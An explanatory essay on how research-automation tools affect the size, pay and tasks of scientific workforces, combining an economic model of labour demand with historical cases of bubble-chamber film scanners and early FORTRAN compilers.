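# How research-automation tools have changed the size and roles of scientific workforces

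## How a tool can raise or lower the demand for researchers

A research-automation tool is a machine, program or method that does a research task people did before. Such tools have measured particle tracks, translated code, read DNA, tested drug compounds, manipulated algebra and predicted the shapes of proteins. Each tool reduced the human labour that some task required. Its effect on the scientific workforce, meaning everyone paid to produce research, is harder to predict, because funders and firms may buy more research once it costs less.

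General-purpose research agents have renewed the question of whether a tool raises or lowers the demand for researchers. These AI systems can carry out many kinds of research tasks in sequence, such as reading, coding, running experiments and writing. The question applies to every field that might use them, including AI safety research, which is the technical work of making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not.

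### Jobs are bundles of tasks

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) asks universities to count their research staff as researchers, technicians or support staff. Researchers choose questions, design studies and interpret results. Technicians prepare samples, run instruments and take measurements. Support staff keep the laboratory running. These roles overlap in practice. A doctoral student counts as a researcher in many laboratories but may spend most of the week on bench work that a technician would do elsewhere.

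The economist James Bessen (2016) defines automation as a machine performing part or all of a task, which reduces or eliminates the human labour that the task needs. A job can survive the automation of some of its tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. The count does not measure how many people lost work, because an occupation that shrinks by nine-tenths still counts as surviving.

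Role changes were far more common. A role change is a change in the tasks that make up a job, whether or not the number of jobs changes.

### The task-based account

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A new tool moves some tasks from people to machines, and the resulting fall in the human labour needed for those tasks is called displacement.

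Displacement lowers the demand for labour, but effects that raise demand usually accompany it. The tool also makes the product cheaper, so buyers want more of it, and producing more requires people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. People may also gain new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In a laboratory, for example, somebody has to calibrate the new instrument, clean up its output and diagnose its failures. Across the US economy, the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* puts 18% of workers between 2011 and 2023 in jobs introduced since 1970.

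The balance between these forces can shift. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their evidence covers the whole economy, not laboratories specifically, but it is a reason to be careful about generalising from one favourable episode.

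A tool's effect on the demand for researchers depends largely on complementarity, which occurs when a cheaper or better tool makes the remaining human work more valuable. An analyst who used to wait a month for measurements can finish more studies when the measurements take a day, so employers have more reason to hire analysts.

### How much more research keeps employment level

Suppose a tool removes a share *a* of the labour in each project. Each project then needs 1 − *a* times as much labour as before, so the number of projects must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to keep employment constant. If the tool removes half the labour, the field must do twice as many projects. At 90% it must do ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many.

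Whether projects multiply like this depends on what they cost and on how buyers respond. Two quantities capture that. The labour share, *s*, is the part of a project's cost that goes on people. The demand elasticity, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity of research bought when its cost falls by one per cent. If the tool is free and wages stay fixed, a project that used to cost 1 now costs 1 − *sa*, and buyers multiply the number of projects by (1 − *sa*)^(−*e*). Multiplying this by the labour in each project gives the factor by which employment changes:

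(1 − *a*)(1 − *sa*)^(−*e*)

A hypothetical research programme has a yearly budget of $1.2 million and runs twelve projects at $100,000 each. Half the cost of a project is pay (*s* = 0.5) and a full-time employee costs $100,000, so the programme employs six people. A free tool then removes half the labour on each project (*a* = 0.5). Each project now costs $75,000, of which $25,000 is pay. If the budget stays at $1.2 million, the programme can run sixteen projects with four people, two thirds of the original workforce. A fixed budget is the case *e* = 1, because the number of projects is inversely proportional to the cost of each.

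The programme does a third more research for the same money and employs two fewer people. The money saved on pay went to other inputs, because sixteen projects use a third more reagents, instrument time and floor space than twelve did, and none of those became cheaper. To keep all six people, the programme would have to run twenty-four projects, at a total cost of $1.8 million. The funder would have to raise spending by half in response to a 25% fall in the cost of a project, which requires an elasticity of demand of ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4.

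If people are the only cost (*s* = 1), the whole saving goes back into pay. The cost of a project halves, so a fixed budget buys twice as many projects and employment does not change. Bessen's model of cloth-making also treats labour as the only cost. Output equals the number of workers times their productivity, and competition holds the price of cloth to its labour cost. A 1% rise in productivity therefore changes employment by about (*e* − 1)%, so employment grows if *e* is above one and shrinks if it is below.

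When research has costs other than labour, a tool raises the demand for researchers only if the price elasticity of demand for research exceeds a break-even value above one. For a tool that removes only a little labour, that value is roughly 1/*s*, where *s* is labour's share of research costs. It rises as the tool removes more labour.

| Labour removed from each project | Growth in projects that keeps employment level | Growth in spending this takes, if *s* = 0.5 | Break-even elasticity, if *s* = 0.5 | Break-even elasticity, if *s* = 2/3 |
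|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.5 times | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 100 times | 50.5 times | 6.7 | 4.3 |

This is because even a free tool can't reduce a project's cost below its non-labour part. With *s* = 0.5, the cost can't fall below half its original level, however little human work remains. When *a* reaches 1, no human work remains, so demand no longer affects employment.

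### Plausible values for the labour share and the elasticity

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes labour to be about two thirds of research and development spending, based on US and OECD sources. The share looks lower at US universities, where pay and benefits made up $51.5 billion of $117.6 billion in R&D spending in the 2024 fiscal year, or 44%, compared with 42% in 2010 (NCSES, *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*). But the 44% understates spending on people, because it leaves out salaries paid from the universities' $26.2 billion of indirect costs and from the $10.5 billion they passed to other organisations (NCSES, *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost*). A labour share between a half and two thirds is therefore a reasonable working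 range for research as a whole, although the share will be far higher for a theoretical mathematics group and far lower for a particle accelerator.

The elasticity is much harder to determine. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, estimated it over two centuries for three American industries, and calls the results very rough. It fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Employment grew while the elasticity was high and shrank after it fell. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers even though each yard took far less labour. Later, similar productivity gains cut jobs. Production employment in American broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000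 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of trade. Bessen attributes the reversal to satiated demand.

His explanation starts from the different uses people have for a good. When cloth is expensive, a household buys one set of clothes. As the price falls, it buys a second set, then curtains, and eventually it has all the cloth it wants. Demand is elastic while most uses are still too expensive, because a lower price makes many of them affordable. Once people have met most of their wants, a further price cut increases sales only a little.

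Research may behave the same way. A cheaper method should greatly increase demand in a field with many questions it could not afford to study, but not in one that has already measured most of what it wanted to. Computing is a familiar example of elastic demand. Compilers made programs cheaper to write, and customers wanted many more of them. But the buyers of research are mostly government agencies, firms and charities, whose budgets depend on politics and profits as well as prices. An agency with a fixed appropriation spends the same total whatever research costs, so its elasticity is one. For elasticity to be higher, the agency must find new money because research has become a better bargain, or new funders must enter.

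The formula also holds wages fixed, whereas a sudden rise in demand for people who take years to train will raise their pay, which limits how many are hired. It uses a single elasticity for the whole fall in cost, which Bessen's figures make doubtful for large changes. It assumes that the tool is free, that buyers receive the full saving, that each project keeps using the same non-labour inputs, and that the tool creates no new human tasks. New tasks would put labour back into each project and reduce *a*.

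### When the tool itself is expensive

If the tool costs a fraction *k* of the old price of a project, employment changes by the factor (1 − *a*)(1 − *sa* + *k*)^(−*e*). In the programme with twelve projects, if the tool costs $12,500 per project, half of what it saves in pay, each project costs $87,500. A budget of $1.2 million then buys fewer than fourteen projects, and the work needs about 3.4 people instead of four. The elasticity needed to keep all six jobs rises from 2.4 to about 5.2. If the tool costs the full $25,000 that it saves, the price of a project stays the same. The programme still runs twelve projects, now with three people, and the other three jobs are lost at any elasticity because there is no price cut to increase demand.

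A tool that barely pays for itself is worse for employment than an excellent one that removes the same labour. Part of the tool's price pays the engineers and programmers who build and maintain it, which may offset some of the job losses.

Jones reaches a similar result by another route. In his model a laboratory with a fixed budget gives a task to a machine only if a dollar spent on the machine produces at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on people. He writes γ for the share of tasks that machines do and *C* for their overall cost advantage over people, and derives labour's share of the budget as

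1 / (1 + [γ/(1 − γ)] · *C*^(θ/(1 − θ)))

where θ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. He assumes that θ is below zero, which means that tasks substitute poorly for each other. Take θ = −1 and a laboratory that starts with people doing everything, then hands half the tasks to machines. If the machines are only just worth using (*C* = 1), labour's share of the budget drops from 100% to 50%. If they are four times as cost-effective as people it is 67%, and at a hundred times it is 91%. With wages and the budget fixed, headcount moves in step. The cheaper the machine becomes, the more money is left for the work it cannot do.

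The recovery depends on θ being negative. If a laboratory could easily use more automated measurements in place of human thought about what to measure, θ would be positive, and a better machine would draw money away from people.

Purchased software seems closer to the free-tool case than instruments are, judging by what universities spend on each. In 2024 they spent $249 million on software for research, about 0.2% of their total research spending, and $3.6 billion on capital equipment, about 3%, according to NCSES. Neither figure includes the time of the staff who write the programs or run the machines.

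### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step that limits total output, so speeding up other steps adds little. If a study takes one week of measurement and one week of interpretation, an instrument that measures instantly would cut the study to the week of interpretation, and further improvements to the instrument could not shorten it.

Jones's θ also determines how strong bottlenecks are. At θ = −1, output follows the harmonic mean of the tasks, an average that the weakest tasks dominate. If machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25. If only half of those tasks improve, because the rest are done by telescopes, buildings and the like, the factor is 1.44. Jones gives an example from his own field, economics. A computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by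 hand, but the understanding of economics has not sped up by anything like that much.

He takes θ = −1 from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated that θ was negative in all the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they analysed and about −1 in the median field. That work looked at how team members' contributions combine, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation, though a sensible one.

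A tool's effect on employment depends on what the bottleneck is. If it is a human step, such as interpreting results, automating the other steps leaves more work for each person who does it, and laboratories have reason to hire more of them. If it is time on a telescope or a reactor, cheaper analysis produces few extra projects, and the analysts whom the tool displaced have no other jobs to move to within the field. This second case corresponds to a low *e* in the formula.

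Where a tool is used in the research process also affects team size. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide the process into generating questions, generating ideas, designing possible solutions and testing them. In their model, a tool that improves questions or ideas raises a team's output without changing its size. A tool that improves design or testing reduces the number of scientists the team needs, so total employment depends on whether the number of teams grows. The gains are larger than in Jones's model because the productivities of the stages multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles output per scientist. That assumption removes Jones's ceiling, except that two of the terms are probabilities and cannot exceed one.

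### Pay can move against headcount

The employment formula holds pay fixed and lets headcount adjust. Agrawal and colleagues also build a model that fixes the numbers of scientists and lets pay adjust. Only some of the scientists know how to use AI. If those who do perform a share τ of all tasks, the others together receive 1 − τ of the value of output. If AI spreads from 20% of tasks to 40%, displacement cuts the others' share from 80% to 60%, and their pay holds up only if higher productivity raises total output by at least a third.

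Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes more training. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

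Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They attribute it to expertise, which raises a job's pay but also limits who can do it. When a tool removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for what is left, and those who do can earn more. When it removes the hard tasks, newcomers can enter and wages fall. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe this as making the work accessible to more people. The number of tasks has a separate effect, since occupations that lost more tasks than they gained also lost workers. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because higher productivity satisfied the demand for bookkeeping.

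The same split could occur between two people at one bench. An instrument that automates a scientist's routine measurements leaves her with the harder part of her job. If another instrument takes over a technician's skilled judgement and leaves him only to load samples, his job becomes easier to fill and probably worse paid.

### Four outcomes to track

A single employment figure can hide most of this. In a field with 100 staff, ten of whom do one measuring task, a free tool that removes 90% of the labour in that task reduces labour per project by 9%. If labour makes up half of project costs and the budget is fixed, the field ends up with about 95 people, with one doing the measuring and 94 doing other tasks, up from 90. With an elasticity of 2, the field stays at 100 people, but the measuring staff still shrink from ten to one.

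Headcount in the automated task directly measures displacement from that task. It can exaggerate the harm if the same people moved to other work in the same laboratory. Headcount across the field shows whether growth elsewhere made up for the loss, but only when compared with what employment would have been without the tool, since a field can grow for unrelated reasons.

Pay can help explain why a workforce has grown when headcount alone can't. If pay rises along with headcount, that suggests stronger demand for those workers. Rising headcount with falling pay is more consistent with a job that has become easier to enter.

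The tasks people do are the hardest of the four to observe, because a job title can stay the same after most of the work it described has changed. Autor and Thompson had to compare official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find out which tasks American occupations had gained and lost. They matched the entries by a statistical measure of meaning, because the two sets almost never used the same words for the same task.

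## Bubble-chamber scanners and automated track reconstruction

Scanners searched photographs of particle collisions for the few that physicists wanted to study. Laboratories relied on them from the 1940s to the 1970s, and the job no longer exists. Physicists first built machines that took over parts of the work. These sped up film analysis and lowered the cost of each result, so laboratories could take more film and keep their staff. Physicists then switched to detectors that made no photographs, which removed the need for scanners however many experiments they ran.

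### From film to result

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid, often hydrogen, kept under pressure so that it stays liquid above its normal boiling point. Operators release the pressure as a beam of particles passes through. The liquid begins to boil along the path of each charged particle, and cameras photograph the trails of bubbles from several angles. A magnetic field bends the paths, and physicists calculate a particle's momentum and charge from the bend. Bubble chambers were the dominant particle detector from the 1960s to the 1980s, according to *Old data, new insights* (2025), an article from the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council.

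Alvarez (1969) said in his Nobel lecture, *Recent Developments in Particle Physics*, that the bubble chambers at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley had produced about ten million stereo photographs. Powell reported in *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* that three chambers at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, were producing more than 300,000 photographs a week at the end of 1965. CERN's two-metre chamber produced over 40 million in twelve years.

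Getting from film to a result took four steps. First, a scanner searched the photographs for the kind of collision under study. An operator then measured points along each track in each camera's view. Next came geometric reconstruction, in which a computer program combined the views into three-dimensional curves and calculated each particle's momentum and direction. In the last step, called fitting, somebody worked out which particles had made the tracks. Energy and momentum must balance at each collision, so a wrong guess about a particle's identity usually makes the sums fail.

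At first physicists did the scanning themselves. Alvarez and his colleagues searched the film from their 10-inch chamber in 1956, and he recalls that somebody was always waiting for a turn at the viewer. Professional scanners later took over, using criteria that physicists wrote. Creţu, in *Human Computers as Instruments*, compares scanners with the people, known as human computers, who analysed astronomical data, and traces the scanner's job to the University of Bristol, where physicists hired their first scanner in 1939 to search photographic emulsions for tracks under a microscope. Searching a plate of four square centimetres took 60 hours. By 1949 Bristol had twelve scanners, all women, and the group had recruited on the principle that the work needed no formal knowledge of physics.

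Madeleine Znoy, a former scanner, described the routine at CERN in an interview published by CERN. Women worked from seven in the morning until ten at night, and men, often students, worked through the night. Shifts lasted only four hours because scanning in the dark strained the eyes. In the early years, scanners wrote down the position of each collision in pencil, as on a map. They could look at hundreds of images in a shift, and Znoy once looked at 750. The physicists thought she must have missed something, but her results were correct.

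In *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, Galison (1992) writes of "armies" of technicians and scanners. Znoy's figures give a rough idea of their size. At 750 photographs a shift, scanning CERN's weekly 300,000 once would have taken 400 shifts, or 80 people working five shifts each. At 300 a shift, it would have taken 200 people. They would have worked in several countries, because CERN sent much of its film to other institutions, including the Rutherford laboratory and the universities of London and Birmingham. The weekly figure of 300,000 is from 1965 and may overstate the usual workload, since the two-metre chamber averaged only about 64,000 photographs a week over its life.

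Physicists did the fitting by hand, plotting the angles of the tracks on a projection of a sphere and adjusting them until energy and momentum balanced. An experienced physicist could solve only a few such problems in a day. Between 1957 and 1959, members of the Berkeley group and two colleagues from other universities wrote programs to do the fitting. A visitor who saw the pile of unanalysed results told Alvarez that he was wasting his people, who could get important results within a month or two if they went back to plotting, but Alvarez kept them programming. The finished software replaced fitting by hand, and the physicists went on to analyse far more collisions.

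### Two designs for automating measurement

Measurement was the next obstacle. In a 1955 document, Alvarez had proposed both Berkeley's 72-inch chamber and semi-automatic measuring machines. His group's first machine was working by 1957, and the laboratory called it the Franckenstein, after Jack Franck, one of its designers.

Alvarez then invented the Scanning and Measuring Projector (SMP), which John Munson helped to develop. *The Scanning and Measuring Projector* (Munson, 1963) describes how a projector threw the photograph onto a white table, where the operator sat and slid a small opening along each track. The operator had to keep the track somewhere inside the opening, about six millimetres wide, while the machine found the exact coordinates from a grid of reference marks beneath the table. A computer checked each track as it arrived and, if the measurement was poor, prompted the operator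 to repeat it while the film was still in place.

At first, the SMP and the machines it was meant to improve on both measured six to ten collisions an hour, and later stages of analysis rejected 25% to 30% of the results. Munson expected that removing one redundant measurement would make the SMP 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He also wanted operators to scan and measure in one sitting, which would have eliminated much of the clerical work of passing lists and punched cards between the two stages. The group held off on combining the stages because it already had plenty of scanning tables and few SMPs.

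In 1959, Paul Hough and Brian Powell began work at CERN on a machine meant to reduce human intervention as far as possible. In the Hough-Powell device (HPD), a spot of light 0.015 millimetres wide crossed each photograph about 1,500 times. Whenever the spot crossed something dark, the machine sent the coordinates to a computer. A program then searched particular regions of the picture for expected patterns.

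The machine and its program could select and measure pictures without an operator on some film from spark chambers, in which a particle leaves a line of sparks between metal plates, because those pictures were simple. Bubble-chamber pictures contained too many irrelevant tracks, so a person first had to look through the film, find each collision and mark three rough points on every track. The machine made the precise measurements later, so the manual work did not delay it.

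The speeds below come from Munson for the Berkeley machines and from Powell for the CERN machines. The CERN machines included Luciole, a version of the HPD that used a cathode ray tube.

| Machine and film | What a person did | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Franckenstein and SMP, bubble chamber, 1963 | Guided the measurement of each track | 6–10 collisions an hour |
| HPD, bubble chamber, 1965 | Found collisions and marked tracks beforehand | 70 collisions an hour |
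| HPD, simple spark-chamber pictures, 1965 | Listed the pictures and the rough position of each collision | 120 collisions an hour |
| HPD, other spark-chamber film, 1964–65 | Loaded the film | 320–1,200 pictures an hour |
| Luciole, spark chamber, 1965 | Loaded the film | 1,800 pictures an hour |

The HPD measured bubble-chamber film seven to twelve times as fast as the early SMP, but its rate of 70 collisions an hour excludes the time people spent preparing the film. It displaced the operators who made precise measurements and gave scanners the extra task of marking tracks. The HPD could even have increased the need for scanners. If one photograph in ten held a collision worth measuring, a scanner working at Znoy's record pace would find about 19 an hour, so keeping one HPD supplied would take nearly four such scanners.

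The Hough-Powell Device (HPD) was close to people in accuracy. Powell compared 691 bubble-chamber collisions that CERN had measured both by hand and with the HPD. The two methods disagreed on 23. The HPD had led to a false interpretation in 11 of these and hand measurement in 7, with 5 unresolved. That difference is too small to show which method was more reliable.

Berkeley achieved fast measurement while keeping human operators. After the SMP, Alvarez's group began using the Spiral Reader, which also had a human operator. That machine and a near twin measured 1.25 million collisions in a year. Even if both ran nonstop, they averaged at least 71 an hour each, about the speed of the HPD on bubble-chamber film three years earlier.

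### The dispute over human judgement

Both camps wanted faster analysis, and neither had a fully automatic way to scan complicated film, but they disagreed about whether full automation was worth pursuing. Galison (1999), in *Author's Response*, explains that Alvarez wanted people and machines to work together at every level of the laboratory, from the lowest-paid scanner to the head physicist, with machines doing the repetitive work and people recognising patterns.

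Galison attributes Alvarez's reliance on human scanners to three commitments. The first was an industrial aim of maximising the number of pictures scanned per hour of labour. The second was a belief that machines would remain worse than people at noticing the unexpected. The third was a view that the most important discoveries would be entirely unknown particles, which Alvarez called "zoo-ons", rather than slightly better measurements of known ones. If so, a machine that overlooked unusual events would miss the most important discoveries.

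Powell acknowledged this weakness, writing that if a pattern lay just outside the region where the program searched, the computer would report that it had found nothing. He expected automatic selection to work soon only for the simplest bubble-chamber events. But he saw no reason to make a machine wait for a person who could do the necessary work in advance, and he hoped to keep reducing that work.

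Alvarez's own experience gave him good reason to trust the human eye. While searching the 1956 film for one kind of particle, he and his colleagues noticed short tracks, all about the same length, that they could not explain. Some began after a gap of a few millimetres. The group eventually realised that a particle called a muon had brought two hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse. A program written to find the events they were looking for would probably have discarded those pictures.

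The episode is weaker evidence for employing scanners. The people who noticed the tracks were physicists free to pursue whatever looked odd, whereas professional scanners worked from a list of criteria. Even the physicists had missed many of the gaps because they assumed the two tracks were unrelated. Stevenson (1993) recounts in *Bubbles 40, The Berkeley Programme* that a scanner named Bonnie Thompson found Berkeley's first example of an anti-lambda, an antimatter particle. But that experiment was looking for particles of this kind, so her find shows skill at the assigned task more than an ability to notice the unexpected.

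People could also see patterns that were not there. Alvarez's group tested this with a program that generated a hundred graphs containing only random variation. They hid the real graph among them and asked physicists which bumps looked significant. The first physicist tested had been confident of his own result, but he failed to pick it out and chose two of the random graphs instead.

### What ended the job

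Faster film machines did not shrink Alvarez's group in the 1960s. At eight collisions an hour, a typical speed in 1963, measuring 1.25 million collisions would have taken about 156,000 hours, or a year's work for 78 operators at 2,000 hours each. Two Spiral Readers running day and night, with one operator each, would have needed about nine people to do the same work. Labour per measurement had fallen by almost 90%, so the number of measurements would have had to rise about ninefold to keep the same number of operators at work.

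Alvarez says that his group's measuring capacity grew with only a modest increase in personnel. He does not separate operators from physicists and programmers, so some operators may have moved to other jobs within the group. But total staff did not fall, which suggests that demand for measured collisions was elastic enough to absorb most of the productivity gain. He expected output to level off at about 1.5 million collisions a year because the group had stopped developing new machines.

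Meanwhile, other physicists were improving detectors that needed no film. In a wire chamber, a charged particle passes through a gas and produces an electrical signal on the nearest wires. A computer records the position directly, so nobody has to search photographs or measure tracks by hand. Software still has to group the signals by particle.

Electronic counters had attractions besides cheaper labour. They were faster and produced data that was easier to analyse, according to Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters* (1998), a review of Galison's history of particle detectors. Counter users also complained about relying on fallible scanners. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, adds that many of these physicists disliked the factory organisation of Alvarez's laboratory. They wanted to build, run and analyse their own experiments, and to adjust the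 apparatus while it was running, which a better film reader could not have let them do.

Accounts of the scanners' decline differ on its cause. STFC says automated analysis gradually replaced many scanning teams by the late 1970s. According to the caption of CERN's photograph *Scanning table* (1960), people instead used such tables until wire chambers were invented. Neither source gives numbers, and STFC cites a 1972 review, which is too early to cover the rest of the decade.

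Physicists had largely abandoned bubble chambers before any machine could replace scanners on all their film, which supports CERN's explanation for the end of the job. Znoy was still at a scanning table in 1976, eleven years after the HPD finished its first bubble-chamber experiment. During the 1970s the University of Birmingham built a system that sent a magnified image of a track to a computer, but an operator still had to choose where to look and steer with a joystick. Andy Chisholm, a Birmingham physicist who now digitises old film, still traces the tracks by hand because he has not managed to automate the search fully. His is largely a one-person project, so his difficulty is weak evidence of what a big laboratory could achieve.

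Film machines probably eliminated many measuring jobs and may have closed some scanning teams, but the switch to electronic detectors better explains why no scanners remained. How many jobs each change eliminated is unknown, and the two causes are hard to separate completely. The cost of scanning made film less attractive, so better film machines may have temporarily preserved some scanning jobs by keeping bubble chambers competitive for longer.

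A laboratory could therefore have learned only a limited amount by studying scanners' productivity. In the Berkeley group in 1968, machines and people were becoming more productive together, and output was growing with no fall in staff. The threat to scanning came from a different kind of detector, the electronic detector, which brought *a* in the employment formula to 1 for scanning and hand measurement, so growth in particle physics could not restore those jobs.

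### After film

Znoy stayed in particle physics, working for OPAL, an experiment at CERN's Large Electron-Positron Collider, and then for the team that coordinated electronics for ATLAS at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The change may have been easier for her because, as a scanner, she had helped to develop and test new measuring systems, moving to another experiment each time a system entered regular use. Her career is a poor guide to what happened to everyone else, because CERN took her interview from a book celebrating its fiftieth anniversary, which was more likely to include people who had stayed. The students on the night shift would mostly have moved on even if experiments had kept using film.

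Particle physics grew as the scanners' occupation disappeared. Berkeley's largest bubble chamber had needed about a hundred people to run, according to Times Higher Education, and the electronic detectors that followed each employed hundreds of physicists, engineers and technicians. By 1999 Galison could contrast Alvarez's group of 30, which had once seemed alarmingly large to his competitors, with collaborations of 2,500 people with doctorates. These figures count different things, but they leave little doubt that the field needed more people after scanning ended. Bigger accelerators as well as better detectors contributed to the growth.

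Some of the new work had begun while film was still in use. By the end of 1965, more than thirty people in CERN's Data Handling Division were working full time on the HPD and Luciole, in a project that had started with one or two people part time. Powell wrote that much of the ingenuity lay in the programs, because the machine only supplied coordinates and a programmer had to work out what they meant. Laboratories had recruited scanners without training in physics or electronics, so most would have needed training before they could take such jobs. Znoy may have gained it by working on new equipment.

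At the LHC, software reconstructs tracks from the signals that charged particles leave as they cross successive layers of a detector. A typical program starts with a few signals that could belong to one particle, predicts where that particle should have crossed the next layer, and adds the signal that fits best. It repeats this through the detector and fits a curve to the chosen signals. Electronics and software also select within moments which collisions to keep, as scanners once did from film. Physicists and engineers write the selection rules, calibrate the detectors and investigate when the reconstructed tracks look wrong.

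## Compilers and the growth in the number of programmers

A compiler is a program that translates written formulas and instructions into a computer's elementary operations. Programmers used to do this translation by hand, so people in the 1950s called compilers and similar tools "automatic programming". The United States went from a few thousand computing jobs in 1954 to about 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973, even though the name suggested that fewer programmers would be needed.

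Computers became cheaper in those years, and businesses found new uses for them. Either change could have created programming jobs without compilers, so compilers are a less clear case of elastic demand than they appear.

### One formula and its machine steps

IBM released FORTRAN, short for "formula translation", to users of its 704 scientific computer in April 1957. The team's leader, John Backus, in *Automatic Programming* (1958), gives as an example a formula for one root of the equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. In FORTRAN it takes one line:

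`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF takes a square root. Without a compiler, a programmer had to break the formula into steps that the machine could do one at a time. In simplified form, they would look like this:

| Part of the formula | Machine steps |
|---|---|
| B/2.0 | Fetch B; divide by 2; store the result in cell H |
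| A*C | Fetch A; multiply by C; store the result in cell P |
| (B/2.0)**2 - A*C | Fetch H; multiply by H; subtract P |
| SQRTF | Jump to the square-root routine and return with the answer |
| -(B/2.0) + …, divided by A | Subtract H; divide by A |
| ROOT = | Store the result in the cell for ROOT |

That makes thirteen instructions, and the programmer also had to keep track of which memory cell held which number. According to Backus, an average FORTRAN statement replaced seven machine instructions. The compiler also saved some calculation by computing B/2.0, which appears twice in the formula, only once.

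Many programmers doubted that a compiler could work. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978), Backus recalls that they regarded programming as a creative art, and that earlier automatic systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. He believed users might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. His team therefore put most of its effort into making the compiled programs fast. The compiler took about 18 person-years to build.

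### What programming cost before and after

Backus writes that in 1954 a computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer itself. Debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time, so programming and debugging together could account for three quarters of the cost of running a computer. Backus expected that share to rise as computers became cheaper, and he cited this as a main reason for proposing FORTRAN.

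The best early measurement comes from IBM's Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of staff and machine time. Its average cost per debugged instruction with FORTRAN was about a quarter of the cost with hand coding. Programs for a given job were about the same length with both methods, so this ratio is a fair guide to the cost of a whole program. Backus adds that writing a program, from start to finish, often took a tenth of the time.

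These figures probably overstate the compiler's benefits. Backus was reporting on his own product, using data from a company that IBM owned. The figures also compared different jobs, so programmers may have chosen FORTRAN for the easier ones. Most other 704 sites could not give accurate programming costs. Backus and Heising also concede in *FORTRAN* (1964) that translation often took up a significant part of the total computer time. The first version of the compiler needed about a minute to translate a program consisting of the single word STOP.

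If the compiler removed three quarters of the labour, customers had to want four times as many programs to keep the same number of programmers employed. Backus estimates that programming and debugging made up between half and three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem by hand coding. With those shares, the employment formula given earlier yields a break-even elasticity between about 1.7 and 2.9. This range is rough because it counts the computer time spent on debugging as labour.

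### What happened to the coder

Early computing projects often divided the work into planning, programming and coding. A planner, usually a scientist or mathematician, chose the equations and a method of solving them. A programmer arranged the method as a sequence of steps, often in a flow chart, and a coder translated each step into machine instructions. In a small group, one person might do all three jobs.

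The managers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited six women who had been doing calculations by hand to "set up" the machine for computations that others had planned. The managers expected this last stage to be simple, but *Making Programming Masculine* (Ensmenger, 2010) describes how much harder it turned out to be. The women learned the wiring so well that they could trace a fault almost to a single vacuum tube. One of them, Betty Holberton, persuaded the mathematician John von Neumann to add an instruction that stopped the machine. Their work already combined coding with parts of programming and engineering.

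A compiler does the coder's central task, so it removed the need for someone who did only that. Nobody knows how many coders lost their jobs, because the first government statistics on programming date from 1970. By then coding had become part of the programmer's job. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, divided computer staff into five occupations, none of them coder. Systems analysts studied a problem and put it into a form that could be programmed. Programmers drew the detailed flow charts and might also write the code. One employer told the bureau that new software was reducing the time its staff spent on routine coding and leaving more for analysis.

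Most coders could plausibly have moved into programming, since employers were short of experienced workers. This is a guess based on the labour market, as no survey tracked the coders.

Even with a compiler, somebody still had to do the routine work of typing each FORTRAN statement onto a punched card. Keypunch operators, who mostly entered data rather than programs, numbered 300,000 in 1970 and far outnumbered programmers. Critchlow and colleagues expected the number of operators to fall to 235,000 by 1980 because computer terminals were replacing cards.

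### Scientists who wrote their own programs

Backus wanted engineers and scientists to be able to program the 704 themselves. A physicist who could write a formula could learn to write it in FORTRAN without first learning how the machine stored numbers. By 1958 people were using the language for reactor design, weather prediction and the analysis of X-ray diffraction. Some also used it for less numerical work, including H. A. Zartner of the US Weather Bureau, whose program printed weather maps.

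Backus and Heising say the compiler opened the 704 to a much larger group of users, but they do not say how many were scientists. Universities helped spread the use of compilers. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* describes computing centres that served academic departments and generally worked in scientific languages such as FORTRAN.

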